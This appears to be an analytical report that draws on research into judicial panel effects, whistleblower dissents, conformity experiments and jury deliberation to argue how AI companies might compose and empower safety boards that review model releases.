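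About 97% of the decisions Cohen studied had no dissent. When Cohen reran the analysis on these unanimous decisions alone, the outcomes still varied with the panel's makeup. Three Democrats might agree on one result and three Republicans on the opposite one. This weakens the argument by Harry Edwards and Patricia Wald, two former chief judges of the D.C. Circuit, that such agreement shows that judges of both parties usually read the law the same way. An AI safety committee that never records a split vote could likewise have reached different decisions with different members.

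Frequent dissent does not prove influence. On panels with two Democratic appointees, Trump's appointees wrote dissents in about 8% of cases, compared with about 3% for other Republican appointees. Yet Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler detected no difference in how those panels ruled. They could have missed an effect smaller than about 5 points, and a judge dissents only after persuasion has failed. Still, a company that wants a board member who will change decisions should not judge candidates by how often they have publicly disagreed.

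### Where party or colleagues made no difference

In three of the subjects that Sunstein and colleagues studied, party hardly mattered. In criminal appeals, Democratic appointees voted for the defendant 36% of the time and Republican appointees 33%. In takings cases, where owners claim that the government has in effect taken their property, Democratic appointees sided with the owners 20% of the time and Republican appointees 23%. In challenges to Congress's power over interstate commerce, both parties' appointees upheld the law at least 95% of the time.

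Sunstein and colleagues offer two possible explanations: Supreme Court precedent left the judges little discretion, or the two parties' appointees agreed about these subjects. Criminal defendants also rarely pay for their appeals, so they bring many that any judge would reject.

The 2004 study's finding of no party effect in criminal appeals has not held up. Its sample contained 1,176 such appeals from three courts. Cohen examined about 200,000 from across the country and found that defendants did better before panels with more Democratic appointees, so the earlier study probably missed a small effect. A weaker claim still holds, that membership matters less where the rules are clear or the two sides agree. For an AI company, a precise rule about which test results require a hold would therefore make the choice of reviewers less important, at least for the risks the rule covers.

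In abortion and capital punishment cases, by contrast, a judge's own party mattered a great deal, but the party of the other judges on the panel had almost no effect. Democratic appointees cast pro-choice votes 70% of the time and Republican appointees 49%. A Democratic appointee voted pro-choice 68% of the time when sitting with two Republican appointees and 73% when sitting with two Democratic appointees. In death penalty cases, Democratic appointees voted for the defendant about twice as often as Republican appointees, again with little sign that their colleagues' party affected their votes.

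The likely reason is that judges hold firm views on these questions and don't give way. On most other subjects, an outnumbered judge often goes along with the other two, which Sunstein and colleagues call a "collegial concurrence". Judges have reason to do this because two colleagues' agreement is some evidence that they are right, a dissent takes time to write and seldom changes the result, and quarrels are unpleasant among people who will work together for years. People with no legal training behave similarly in experiments on conformity.

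The samples were small (101 abortion cases and 181 capital cases), but the distinction is useful for AI boards. If members already have settled convictions on a question, such as whether anyone should publish the weights of powerful models, an added skeptic will contribute one vote and do little to change the others. The same skeptic may change several votes when most members are unsure, for example about how to read an ambiguous test of a model's honesty.

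### Gender and other differences

A company that wants a varied board may start with visible traits such as gender. The court evidence on gender is mixed. Sunstein and colleagues examined 470 sexual harassment cases and found that women were no more likely than men to vote for the plaintiff, and that having a woman on the panel did not change the other judges' votes. But according to Kastellec, Boyd, Epstein and Martin (2010) and two earlier teams found that male judges were more likely to support claims of discrimination in employment and sex discrimination cases when a woman sat with them. Another study he cites found that panels with a nonwhite judge were more likely to uphold affirmative action.

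Both findings could be true, because they concern different sets of cases and harassment suits are only a part of discrimination law. Neither suggests an effect in all kinds of cases. In *Judges Judging Judges*, Cohen and Dehejia (2024) studied how often appeals panels reverse trial judges and found substantial polarization by party but none by gender. After 2000, moving from an all-Republican to an all-Democratic panel raised the reversal rate for trial judges appointed by Republican presidents by about 9 percentage points, against a baseline of 39%. The increase was about a third smaller for trial judges appointed by Democratic presidents.

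The pattern also appeared among judges who had joined the bench before 2000, so new appointments can't explain all of it. Sitting judges had started to behave differently. A company could therefore choose a well-balanced board and find a few years later that the same members' views had moved further apart or become alike.

Gender mattered only on questions where women may have had relevant experience. On an AI board, which experience is relevant depends on what the board is reviewing. A virologist may change a decision about biological risk but have no special influence on one about hacking.

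### Why like-minded groups go further

Group polarization is the tendency of people who lean one way to lean further that way after talking to each other. Sunstein and colleagues cite experiments in which moderately feminist women became more feminist after discussion, and others in which juries inclined to award punitive damages chose sums well above what their median member had favored beforehand.

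Psychologists have three main explanations for why like-minded groups become more extreme. Members know more arguments for their side than against it, so discussion gives each of them new reasons to go further. They also want to look good to each other, and adjust their positions once they see where the group stands. And hearing others agree makes them more confident and therefore less cautious. Sunstein and colleagues think that, among judges, the lopsided supply of arguments matters most, because judges are busy and don't always have time to think up the case against their own view.

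Sunstein and colleagues point out that every panel of judges hears lawyers on both sides, so the lawyers can't explain why unified panels behave differently from mixed ones. An AI board usually has no opposing lawyer. It hears from the staff who built and tested the model, many of whom would like to see it released. If no member is inclined to argue for holding it back, nobody in the room may do so. Polarization could therefore be a bigger problem for AI boards than for courts, though no one has measured it on AI boards.

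The court data can't prove that polarization causes the gap between unified and mixed panels. Three like-minded judges could make each other more extreme, or a lone judge from the other party could moderate two colleagues, and either would produce a gap. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher would need to know what each judge thought before the discussion, which courts don't record. An AI board could easily record this by having members write down a provisional vote and a probability that the model is unsafe before they meet. If the members' estimates regularly ended up more extreme than their initial average, the board would have direct evidence of polarization.

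### A moderate ruling may still be wrong

The main objection to using this research to argue for mixed boards is still that a shift in votes may not be an improvement. Cohen says the data can't show whether Democratic appointees protect weak litigants too much or Republican appointees protect them too little.

The same difficulty would arise with AI releases. Suppose a board of like-minded members reviews 100 models, of which 10 are unsafe. It holds five of the unsafe models and releases the other five, and it also holds five safe models, which are false holds. The company then replaces one member with someone more cautious, and the board holds 20 models instead of 10. If four of the ten extra holds are unsafe models, unsafe releases fall from five to one and false holds rise from five to eleven. If all ten are safe models, unsafe releases stay at five and false holds rise to fifteen. Someone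 who saw only the share of models held could not tell the two cases apart. If an unsafe release does four times as much harm as a false hold, total harm falls from 25 units to 15 in the first case and rises to 35 in the second.

Sunstein and colleagues accept much of this objection but think it goes too far. Sometimes the law does favor one answer, and a judge from the other side makes it harder for the majority to overlook that. This is called the whistleblower effect because the judge restrains a majority that departs from the rules, and it has its own body of evidence. They add that when nobody knows which side is right, a mixed panel will at least hear more of the reasonable arguments. They limit this to reasonable views, since a scientific panel gains nothing from a member who believes the earth is flat.

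The panel figures also support an argument for mixed panels that does not depend on knowing which side is right. Since the lottery gives all panels comparable cases, the 61% and 34% figures in the 2004 study imply that all-Democratic and all-Republican panels would have disagreed in at least 27% of cases. If each case has one right answer, one of the two panels is wrong whenever they disagree, so their error rates must add up to at least 27 percentage points. The corresponding minimum for the two kinds of mixed panel is lower, at 11 points.

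Mixed panels don't necessarily make fewer mistakes. If all-Democratic panels had been right every time, every mixed panel would have done worse than they did, and the same holds for all-Republican panels. Mixing protects an institution that doesn't know which side to trust from relying entirely on the wrong one. It also makes the outcome depend less on who happens to sit that day, which benefits a litigant or a company even if the average decision is no better.

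One argument for letting unified groups decide is that they produce a wider spread of rulings, which gives the Supreme Court more ideas to choose from. Sunstein and colleagues mention this argument but don't find it persuasive, because the Court reviews very few cases and the appeals courts usually have the last word. The argument is even weaker for AI releases, because a higher body seldom exists and a released model may be hard to withdraw.

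### Choosing the members of an AI board

The most transferable finding is that a member can affect a group's decisions without controlling them. A company that appoints one skeptic to a three-person board should expect some change, even though the other two can always outvote the skeptic. In the newest court data, adding one judge from the other party shifted decisions by about 7 points, and giving that party the majority shifted them by another 9. Granting one seat is therefore a real concession, though a smaller one than granting a majority. Nobody knows how the effect of a single seat shrinks on a board of nine or eleven, since almost all the court evidence comes from groups of three.

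Some institutions already write such a mix into their rules. By law, no more than three of the five members of the US Securities and Exchange Commission may belong to the same party. For courts, the legal scholars Emerson Tiller and Frank Cross proposed requiring or encouraging mixed panels. Cohen describes a method that draws two judges at random and, if they come from the same party, draws the third from the other party. A company with a pool of reviewers could quickly adopt this procedure if it could identify each reviewer's camp.

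Choosing AI reviewers who will disagree is harder than choosing judges who will, because AI reviewers have no label like party, which predicts judges' votes fairly well across most areas of law. Job titles are a poor guide, since outside experts may be as keen on a release as employees are, and two safety researchers may disagree about whether hacking or loss of control is the greater danger. Past statements are a better guide where they exist, as with Christiano's published estimates of the risk of losing control over AI, but most reviewers have never made any. A company could instead ask candidates how they would have voted on a few past or invented release decisions, and use their answers to choose members who disagree on the questions the board faces.

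Financial and professional ties can also divide reviewers, and ties can matter even when the reviewers are machines. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports on panels of AI models that judge other models' answers. A panel with one judge from the same model family as one of the candidates reached a different result from a balanced panel of four in 18.5% of comparisons.

Of the differences between courts and AI oversight bodies, who chooses the members should worry companies' critics most. Courts have mixed panels largely because the two parties have alternated in holding the presidency. Kastellec estimates that about 70% to 80% of panels since the mid-1950s have included appointees of both parties, though no rule requires it. When Democrats held the presidency for twenty years, some courts lost this mix. Every judge on the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, was a Democratic appointee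 from 1945 to 1953.

A company's management is like a party that never loses an election, because it makes every appointment. If 10% of the people it considers suitable are strongly inclined to caution, a board of three picked at random from them will have no such member 73% of the time. If management prefers easy colleagues, that will happen even more often. Federal judges also serve for life, whereas a company can often decline to reappoint a member who has become a nuisance. To keep a board mixed, someone other than management probably has to fill at least one seat and protect whoever sits in it.

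Companies also lack the random assignment that made the research on judges possible. They may send their most worrying models to their most cautious reviewers, who will then hold back more models whether or not they are too cautious. Assigning reviewers at random would fix this, but only for bodies that make many decisions, because detecting a 7-point shift reliably takes roughly 800 decisions by each kind of panel. That is feasible for routine safety reviews of small updates but not for major releases, which involve far too few decisions. Kolter's testimony mentioned two formal requests for delay.

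Finally, appeals judges decide on a fixed record of evidence, so a judge from the other political party can offer a different reading of it but no new facts. A member of an AI board can ask for another test, call an outside expert or read logs that nobody else has opened. The court studies don't measure that contribution, which may be most of what a dissenter there has to offer.

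## Why one outvoted judge can restrain the other two

Two judges on a panel of three can decide a case without the third. Yet when the third comes from the other party, the two often vote differently than they would with a like-minded colleague. Their shift is harder to explain than why an outnumbered judge might give in. The reason matters for AI boards because a lone skeptic's influence in court may depend on things a company's board lacks, such as a higher court.

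### The whistleblower account

Cross and Tiller proposed an explanation in *Judicial Partisanship and Obedience to Legal Doctrine* (1998). Suppose two judges on a panel prefer a result that a Supreme Court rule forbids. If the third judge shares their preference, the panel can bend the rule without objection from any member. But if the third judge prefers the result the rule requires, that judge can write a dissent showing how the majority departed from the rule. A higher court may notice the dissent and reverse the decision. Because the majority can foresee this, it may follow the rule from the start, and then no dissent appears.

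The lone judge has this leverage only when the rule supports their position. When the rule favors the majority's preferred result, the lone judge has no disregard for it to expose, so a third judge from the other party should make little difference. Cross and Tiller tested their account by comparing these two situations.

The rule Cross and Tiller chose came from *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision that was overruled in 2024. It told judges to accept a federal agency's reading of an unclear statute if the reading was reasonable. Judges who disliked an agency's policy could easily avoid the rule by declaring the statute clear and the agency wrong. In 1995, for example, three Republican appointees struck down an Environmental Protection Agency regulation on renewable additives in gasoline, saying that the statute's plain meaning did not allow it. A single opinion like this doesn't prove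 that the judges were evading *Chevron*, so Cross and Tiller looked for a pattern across many cases.

They collected the D.C. Circuit's decisions from 1991 to 1995 that applied *Chevron*. They classed an agency's policy as liberal if an industry group had challenged it, and usually as conservative if a public interest group or an individual had. They then recorded whether the panel accepted the agency's reading, which left 155 cases with a clear political direction.

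| Panel | Accepted the agency's reading when the majority liked the policy | Accepted it when the majority disliked the policy |
|---|---|---|
| All from one party | 10 of 14 (71%) | 7 of 21 (33%) |
| Mixed | 37 of 44 (84%) | 47 of 76 (62%) |

When the rule went against the majority's politics, mixed panels followed it almost twice as often as unified ones. The difference is statistically significant but imprecise, with only 21 cases on unified panels and a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 51 percentage points. Mixed panels also deferred more often when the rule suited the majority and there was nothing to expose (84% against 71%). This smaller gap could easily be chance, but if it is real, something besides whistleblowing explains part of the larger one.

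Cross and Tiller doubted that fear of reversal explains the whole effect. The Supreme Court had a Republican majority throughout those years, so Republican judges had little reason to fear that it would reverse their conservative rulings. Yet they often accepted liberal agency policies. Cross and Tiller suggest that judges sometimes bend a rule without noticing, and find it hard to continue once a colleague points it out. They also checked whether a few moderate Republicans accounted for these decisions. No Republican judge sat on even half of the Republican-majority panels that accepted a liberal policy, and the one who sat on the most, David Sentelle, was known as a staunch conservative.

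A company setting up an AI board would need to know why majorities restrain themselves. If they fear reversal, a skeptic on the board needs an outside reviewer to appeal to. If they are embarrassed by their own reasoning, the skeptic may only need to know the rules and speak up.

### Support from above

To separate the two versions, we can ask whether a lone judge has more influence when the courts above are sympathetic. The full circuit, meaning all the active judges of that appeals court, can rehear a panel's case "en banc", and the Supreme Court can take it after that. In *Hierarchical and Collegial Politics on the U.S. Courts of Appeals* (2011), Kastellec predicted that a lone judge would move the majority most when both of these courts leaned the lone judge's way, and not at all when both leaned towards the majority.

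He tested this on 2,100 cases from 1986 to 2005, all on subjects where earlier research had found panel effects. The Supreme Court was conservative throughout, so a lone Republican judge always had its support and a lone Democrat never did, but control of the circuits varied.

| Majority on the panel | Who supports the lone judge from above | Majority judges' liberal votes without the lone judge | With the lone judge | Shift |
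|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic, in a Republican circuit | Full circuit and Supreme Court | 67% | 48% | 19 points |
| Democratic, in a Democratic circuit | Supreme Court only | 62% | 52% | 10 points |
| Republican, in a Democratic circuit | Full circuit only | about 35% | about 35% | none |
| Republican, in a Republican circuit | Neither | 27% | 34% | 7 points |

Lone Republicans supported by both reviewers had by far the largest effect, as Kastellec predicted. But lone Democrats without support from either reviewer still shifted Republican majorities by 7 points. Fear of reversal can't explain that, so some of the influence must arise within the panel. Kastellec also predicted that lone Democrats supported only by the full circuit would have more effect than those with no support, but they had no detectable effect. That estimate is imprecise, and the difference between the two groups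 may be chance.

Comparing the parties is also a problem because every Democratic majority in the data faced a hostile Supreme Court and no Republican majority did. Democrats may simply have been easier to persuade. The 2017–2025 data described earlier give some reason for caution, since one Democrat shifted outcomes as much as one Republican did even though the Supreme Court was conservative in those years too. Comparing Democratic majorities across the two kinds of circuit avoids the problem of comparing parties and points to the full circuit as a source of the lone judge's influence.

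Kim (2009), in *Deliberation and Strategy on the United States Courts of Appeals*, reached a similar conclusion about the circuit with a different method. Using sex discrimination cases from 1995 to 2002, Kim measured how often judges voted against their own party's usual direction. The Supreme Court's leanings made no difference, but when the lone judge was closer to the circuit as a whole than to the panel's majority, the majority judges voted along party lines less often and the lone judge did so more often. Kim later wrote, in *Exploring Panel Effects*, that the study was not meant to test Cross and Tiller's hypothesis.

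Review is so rare that it is easy to believe judges ignore the Supreme Court. According to Kim's figures, about 10% of appeals decisions include a dissent, but full circuits rehear fewer than 1% and the Supreme Court reviews about 0.14%. Two of the judges these theories describe were unconvinced by the whistleblower account. Patricia Wald wrote that threats of dissent do little to change a panel's course, and Harry Edwards called the hypothesis "absurd". Their experience is some evidence against it, though judges also have reason to prefer an account in which colleagues persuade each other to one in which they have to police each other.

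The full circuit may influence panels without rehearing many cases. Its earlier decisions bind them, so a lone judge can quote those decisions to colleagues who don't fear reversal but want to get the law right. Kastellec's results fit this explanation as well as they fit a threat of reversal. *Deferring, Deliberating, or Dodging Review* (2020) tried to separate the mechanisms in search-and-seizure cases from 1953 to 2010. It found some evidence that judges defer to colleagues, persuade each other and act strategically, with strategy having the strongest and most consistent effect.

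### Digging for facts

A lone judge may also change the outcome by finding something the others missed. *Left, Right, and Center* (Spitzer and Talley, 2011) models how this can happen without a rule or a higher court. Each judge has a political leaning θ, negative for liberals and positive for conservatives, and the facts of the case have a value x, where higher values favor the conservative policy. The judge's loss from policy y, which is −1 for liberal and 1 for conservative, is (x + θ − y)². The loss from the liberal policy exceeds the loss from the conservative one by 4(x + θ), so a judge wants the conservative policy whenever their best estimate of x is above −θ. A Democrat with θ = −1 needs an estimate above 1, while a Republican with θ = 1 needs an estimate above only −1.

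Nobody knows x exactly, but any judge can do more research to improve the estimate, and the whole panel then learns the result. Suppose a panel has two of these Democrats and one Republican, and the current estimate is 0. The Democrats favor the liberal policy and, in Spitzer and Talley's numerical example, don't think more research is worth the effort. The Republican does, because a finding that raised the estimate above 1 would win over both colleagues. If the estimate were already 1.5, the Republican would prefer no more research. The lone judge therefore investigates selectively, but the findings can still make the decision better informed.

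In that example, replacing one of three Democrats with a Republican raised the rate at which the panel overturned a Democratic agency's liberal decisions from 6.2% to 7.2%, and left the rate for conservative decisions unchanged at 18.1%. Spitzer and Talley also brought the model within about 2 percentage points, on average, of the voting rates in real cases. But they adjusted six parameters to match six rates, so a close fit was easy to get, and they say this was not a test of the model.

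In the model, what a larger board investigates depends only on its middle member and its two most extreme members, so one committed skeptic has the same effect among nine people as among three. This holds only if investigating is equally burdensome for every member and nobody distorts what they find. Research on courts offers little evidence about whether the result holds in practice, but the result gives a company a reason to let individual members order tests without first winning a vote.

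### Trading votes for the opinion

Judges might also bargain. Two Republicans could agree to the result a Democratic colleague wants, and in return one of them would write a unanimous opinion whose reasoning favors Republicans in later cases. Choi and Gulati (2008), in *Trading Votes for Reasoning*, call this "covering", because the moderate vote hides the opinion's partisanship.

Researchers examined 2,514 opinions from 1998 and 1999 and counted how often the judge writing each opinion cited judges from the other party in other circuits. On mixed panels in politically prominent subjects, such as civil rights and campaign finance, judges gave 42% of their citations outside the circuit to the other party's judges, who had written 47% of the opinions available to cite. There was no such gap in less prominent subjects.

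The evidence for a trade is thin. Choi and Gulati did not measure votes in these cases but assumed from earlier studies that the judges had moderated them. In the full statistical model, the key result was significant only at the 10% level. The opinions of mixed panels in prominent subjects were also about as partisan as those of unified panels, which suggests only that a colleague from the other party did not moderate the reasoning. The possibility should still interest a skeptic on an AI board, because a majority might agree to restrict one release while writing reasons that make it easier to approve the next one in full. A skeptic who looked only at the vote would miss this.

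### What a dissent costs

A dissent can have force only if a member is willing to write it. Let p be how much a dissent raises the chance of changing the decision, V the value the member places on changing it, E the effort of dissenting and G the loss of colleagues' goodwill. The member dissents when p × V > E + G.

This rule fits some of the research. Spitzer and Talley report that, in a 2011 study by Epstein, Landes and Posner, judges dissented less in courts with heavier caseloads, where time is scarcer and E is presumably higher. Judges dissented more in larger courts, where any two of them sit together less often and a quarrel may matter less. In Fischman's 2009 model, the lone judge is also more likely to join the majority when dissenting is more burdensome.

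The rule does not explain why the majority would change its position. As Kim points out, if effort and goodwill were all that mattered, only the lone judge would give way. Fischman gives one possible reason in an earlier paper, which Kastellec summarizes. A dissent also makes work for the majority, who have to respond to it and may prefer to concede. A likely enough reversal would give them a stronger reason to do so.

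Suppose a member of an AI board values stopping a release at 100 units, and dissenting uses up effort and goodwill worth 5 units. If dissents go into a file and change one decision in 50, the expected gain is 2 units, less than the 5 used up, so the member keeps quiet. If an outside reviewer overturns the majority after one dissent in ten, the expected gain is 10 units and the member dissents.

Now suppose the release breaks the board's rules but is worth 20 units to the majority. If overturned, they would lose those 20 units and another 80 in embarrassment. Going ahead has an expected value of 20 − 100p, where p is the chance of being overturned. When p is 10%, that is still 10 units, so they release the model despite the dissent. They follow the rules only if p is above 20%.

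In this example, the skeptic dissents only when p is between 5% and 20%. Below 5% the skeptic doesn't bother, and above 20% the majority complies, so the skeptic has nothing to object to. A board that never records a dissent may therefore have a very weak check on its majority or a very strong one. Outsiders can't tell which unless they know what happens to dissents.

### Why an ally's alarm is more believable

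A reviewer who can look at only a few decisions has to choose which dissents to take seriously. In *Signaling and Counter-Signaling in the Judicial Hierarchy*, Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec (2015) argue that a dissent carries more weight when it comes from a judge whose views are close to the majority's.

Suppose an outside reviewer wants to hold back every AI model with a risk score above 30, but a board's majority holds back only those above 70. The reviewer can't see a score without a costly investigation. A very cautious member, who would hold back anything above 20, objects to every model that the majority wrongly releases, so the reviewer can't tell from the objection whether the score is 35 or 65. A member who would hold back only models above 60 objects far less often, but when they do, the reviewer knows that the released model scores between 60 and 70.

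Beim and colleagues tested the idea on appeals decisions from 1986 to 2002, using every case that a full circuit reheard and a random sample of those it didn't. The chance of a rehearing was 17% when the dissenter was ideologically close to the majority and 3% when the dissenter was far from it. The ideological distance between the circuit and the panel mattered even more. A dissent raised the chance of a rehearing by about 46 percentage points when the two were far apart and about 3 when they were close.

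These figures show which dissents lead reviewers to rehear a case, but they don't show that majorities change their decisions because they fear an ally's dissent. A glaring mistake might also provoke both the ally's dissent and the rehearing, in which case the dissent itself has less effect than the figures suggest.

For a company choosing board members, the finding is in tension with Spitzer and Talley's model. In that model, the member furthest from the middle has the strongest reason to investigate, but a reviewer may also discount that member's objections. Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's safety committee, has already made public his worries about losing control of AI, so an objection from him would surprise nobody. An objection from a director who also sits on the company's board would be stronger evidence that something had gone wrong. A board with both kinds of member could have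 the skeptic investigate and then see whether anyone closer to management is persuaded.

### What an AI board would need

The 7-point shift in Kastellec's data suggests that some of a lone judge's influence doesn't depend on a higher court, and a skeptic on an AI board might have the same kind of influence. The whistleblower effect itself does depend on a higher court, so a company would have to do more to reproduce it.

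A dissenter can restrain the majority only if a written standard is precise enough for people to recognize a departure from it. Even *Chevron* left judges some room to avoid applying it, and a charter that asks only whether a release is "responsible" would leave a majority much more. OpenAI's committee can hold a model that has passed every threshold, but a majority that chooses not to do so hasn't broken any rule that a dissenter could cite.

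The dissenter must also be able to see everything the majority sees. All three judges on a panel receive the same briefs and record, so the lone judge can check the majority's account against them. A board member who gets only management's summary cannot check that summary against the documents. Helen Toner learned that GPT-4 approvals were missing only because she asked for the documents.

The reviewer has to be outside the body and willing to rule against its majority. In Kastellec's data, Democratic majorities conceded more to a lone Republican when the full circuit leaned Republican. An appeal to a chief executive who wants the release as much as the majority does would therefore probably not restrain the majority. State attorneys general might be better placed to review the decisions of OpenAI's committee, but their agreement with OpenAI does not require the company to report votes or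 dissents, so they might never learn of an objection.

Finally, there must be a real chance that the reviewer will reverse the decision. The reviewer can leave most decisions alone, as full circuits do, as long as a serious dissent makes review much more likely. An appeals court can correct a ruling months later, but a company can't recall a model once it has published the weights, so the reviewer must be able to act before such a release.

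## What one dissenter does to a group in experiments and juries

A judge outvoted two to one can still rely on legal rules, a written record and a higher court. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch studied people who had only their own eyesight to rely on when a group disagreed with them. His experiments suggest that one dissenter can greatly help others who disagree with the majority, but research on juries suggests that a lone dissenter almost never wins.

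### Asch's lines

In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) described a test that almost anyone can pass. Seven to nine male college students looked at a line on one card and said aloud, in seating order, which of three lines on another card had the same length. All but one were confederates, people secretly working for Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. The real subject sat near the end and heard most of them before he spoke.

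People who judge these lines without group pressure make mistakes less than 1% of the time, but Asch's 123 subjects accepted the majority's wrong answer 36.8% of the time. About a quarter of them never gave in, while some gave in almost every time. Subjects were wrong 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, and the rate stayed at roughly that level with up to fifteen opponents. A skeptic on a board of four may therefore feel nearly as much pressure as one on a board of sixteen.

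Subjects made only a quarter as many errors when one other person broke the majority's unanimity by giving the right answer throughout. Asch then tried dissenters who were also wrong. When the majority chose the worst line and the dissenter chose one closer to the truth, the majority's effect fell by about a third, and most of the remaining errors were the milder kind. When the majority chose the milder error and the dissenter chose the worst line, subjects' error rate fell to 9%, about as low as with a partner who was right.

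In one series, the partner answered correctly for six rounds and then joined the majority. Subjects then began to give in about as often as people who had never had an ally. Their errors rose less when the partner instead left the room, supposedly for an appointment with the dean.

### The 2023 replication

Asch's subjects were American men in the 1950s who had nothing to gain from being right. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 men and women at the University of Bern, each facing five confederates. The error rate was 33%, compared with an average of 25% in an earlier review of 44 close replications.

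Franzen and Mader paid about half of their subjects one Swiss franc for each correct answer, and this group's error rate was 25%. The payment reduced conformity but did not eliminate it, though a franc is a small reward. They also describe an earlier experiment by Baron and colleagues, with only 90 participants, in which the most accurate could earn $20. The prize cut conformity by about half when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard. If this result is right, high stakes could make board members rely more on each other's opinions when test results are difficult to interpret, which is when a board most needs independent opinions.

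The subjects in Bern also answered five political questions after hearing the confederates all say yes or all say no. When the confederates said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of subjects agreed, compared with 29% when the confederates said they shouldn't. The average gap across the five questions was 38 percentage points. Nobody answered without hearing the group first, so this gap combines the influence of both answers. If the two were equally influential, each shifted agreement by about 19 points. The questions were also general, and many students may never have thought about them.

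Real discussion can also change people's minds. *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* (Mallinson and Hatemi, 2018) studied 58 participants' opinions on a local political issue. According to Franzen and Mader's summary, 38% of participants changed their minds after a group discussion of 30 to 45 minutes, compared with 8% of those who only read information contradicting their view. Conformity doesn't explain all of the difference, because a discussion supplies arguments as well as pressure.

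### Two reasons to give in

Psychologists distinguish two reasons for yielding to a group. Under informational influence, people treat others' answers as evidence about what is true, while under normative influence they go along to avoid disapproval. Asch found both when he interviewed his subjects. Some quickly decided that they were wrong and the group was right. Others didn't want to spoil the experiment, or thought that disagreeing revealed a defect they had to hide.

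An ally seems mainly to remove the fear of disapproval. The dissenter who chose the worst line also rejected the subject's answer, so he gave the subject no reason to trust it. But the subject was no longer alone in disagreeing with the majority, and he made about as few errors as he would have with a truthful partner. This evidence isn't conclusive, because even a wrong dissenter shows that the majority's answer isn't obvious to everyone. The payments in Bern also suggest that fear of disapproval matters. Being paid a franc gives no information about which line is longer, so the people who answered correctly because of it had probably suspected the truth already, unless they looked more carefully.

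The majority in Asch's experiments was wrong by design, so every concession to it counted as an error. But on an AI board, a virologist who defers to a security expert about hacking is probably improving the decision. Board members should learn from each other's evidence without fearing each other's disapproval, and having an ally reduces that fear without changing the evidence.

### Two people who call blue green

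Serge Moscovici, a French psychologist, reversed Asch's design to study how a minority influences a majority. *Minority Influence* (Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues, 2016) describes the experiment he published with Lage and Naffrechoux in 1969. Groups of six people judged the color of slides that were all blue and differed only in brightness. Two of the six were confederates who called the slides green.

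When the confederates said "green" every time, the other four people said it 8.42% of the time. When the confederates said it in only two-thirds of the rounds, the others said it 1.25% of the time, which was not statistically different from the 0.25% among people who answered privately with no confederates.

A majority gets far more open agreement than a minority. In a 1976 experiment with the same slides, four consistent confederates got the two real participants to say "green" 40% of the time, while two consistent confederates facing four participants managed 10%. Afterwards, each participant judged a series of shades running from blue to green. Only those who had faced the consistent minority judged the shades differently from people who had faced no confederates. Those who had agreed aloud with the majority showed no such change. In the 1969 experiment, too, participants who had faced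 a consistent minority differed from those who had faced no confederates, and began to see green earlier in the series.

Moscovici used "compliance" to mean public agreement without private change, and "conversion" to mean a private change that people may not admit to. He proposed that people who disagree with a majority concentrate on ending the disagreement, whereas people who face a stubborn minority look harder at the thing being judged to find out whether the minority could be right. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) tested for conversion using a response that is harder to fake, the afterimage people see on a white screen after a colored slide is removed. Participants' reported afterimages changed when they believed the person saying "green" belonged to a minority, and changed more after she had left.

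The evidence for private change is the less secure part of this research. Butera and colleagues review years of criticism of the claim that minorities and majorities influence people in such different ways. The slides were in fact blue, so the confederates were moving people towards a mistake. A persistent minority can therefore persuade people whether or not it is right.

Some kinds of persistence work better than others. In a 1974 experiment, confederates who said "green" for some slides and "green-blue" for others, depending on the brightness, persuaded more people than confederates who always said "green". Gabriel Mugny later found that political minorities won more open agreement when they were "rather" in favor of some of their positions than when they were "absolutely" in favor of all of them. A board member who objects to every release resembles the confederate who always says "green".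 A member who objects to models that evade restrictions in testing and approves the rest is just as consistent, but also gives colleagues information about each model.

### What happens in the jury room

A dissenter seems to have much less effect on a jury. In the 1950s Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel interviewed jurors from 225 criminal trials about their first ballot, the first vote a jury takes. In *The American Jury* (1966) they reported that the side with a majority on that ballot won more than 90% of the time, and they concluded that deliberation did little to decide the outcome. They also found that juries rarely failed to agree on a verdict unless the first ballot was substantially divided. They wrote that one or two jurors apparently needed "companionship at the beginning of the deliberations" to hold out to the end.

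How many others side with a dissenter matters a great deal. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) combined studies that recorded jurors' preferences before deliberation, most of which used mock juries.

| Jurors for conviction and for acquittal at the start | Number of juries | Convicted | Acquitted | Hung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 1 | 25 | 92% | 0% | 8% |
| 10 and 2 | 17 | 65% | 0% | 35% |
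| 9 and 3 | 27 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| 8 and 4 | 17 | 29% | 18% | 53% |
| 5 and 1 | 164 | 83% | 3% | 14% |
| 4 and 2 | 365 | 45% | 20% | 35% |

It took three dissenters to hang a twelve-person jury more often than not, and four to win any acquittals. These samples are small, and mock juries hang more often than real ones, partly because many had only about half an hour to deliberate. In the six-person data, which cover many more juries, a second dissenter raised the chance of winning over the rest of the jury from 3% to 20%. Some of that increase comes from the majority having one vote fewer, and some may come from cases with weaker evidence, which produce more dissenters.

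Dissenters who wanted a conviction did much worse. When two of them faced four jurors who favored acquittal, they won less than 4% of the time. This is probably because the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so a juror arguing for acquittal only has to raise a doubt. A company can give its skeptics a similar advantage by requiring the people who want a release to show that it is safe.

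Real juries overturn large majorities a little more often than the mock ones. *The Hung Jury*, by Hans, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, covers trials in four American courts in 2000 and 2001. Of 89 juries with a strong first-ballot majority for conviction, 11 acquitted. Of 71 with a strong majority for acquittal, 3 convicted. About four in ten jurors said their jury's first vote came in the middle of deliberations or later, so a dissenter could have persuaded several people before that vote. Those people would appear in the data as members of the majority from the start. Kalven and Zeisel therefore probably underestimated how often discussion changes jurors' minds.

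### Private doubts

A jury's final vote also doesn't show all the disagreement among its members. *A Jury of One* (Waters and Hans, 2008) used the same four-court survey, which asked jurors what verdict they would have reached if deciding alone. On at least 38% of juries, or 54% by a broader measure, someone preferred a different outcome from the jury's. Of 351 such jurors, 269 went along with the others and 82 held out on juries that hung. Juries that reached a verdict despite private dissent usually had only one dissenter, while half of the hung juries had three or more.

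Some jurors may have misread the question and reported what they thought before deliberating, or what they would have done without the judge's instructions on the law. Even so, many jurors seem to keep their doubts to themselves.

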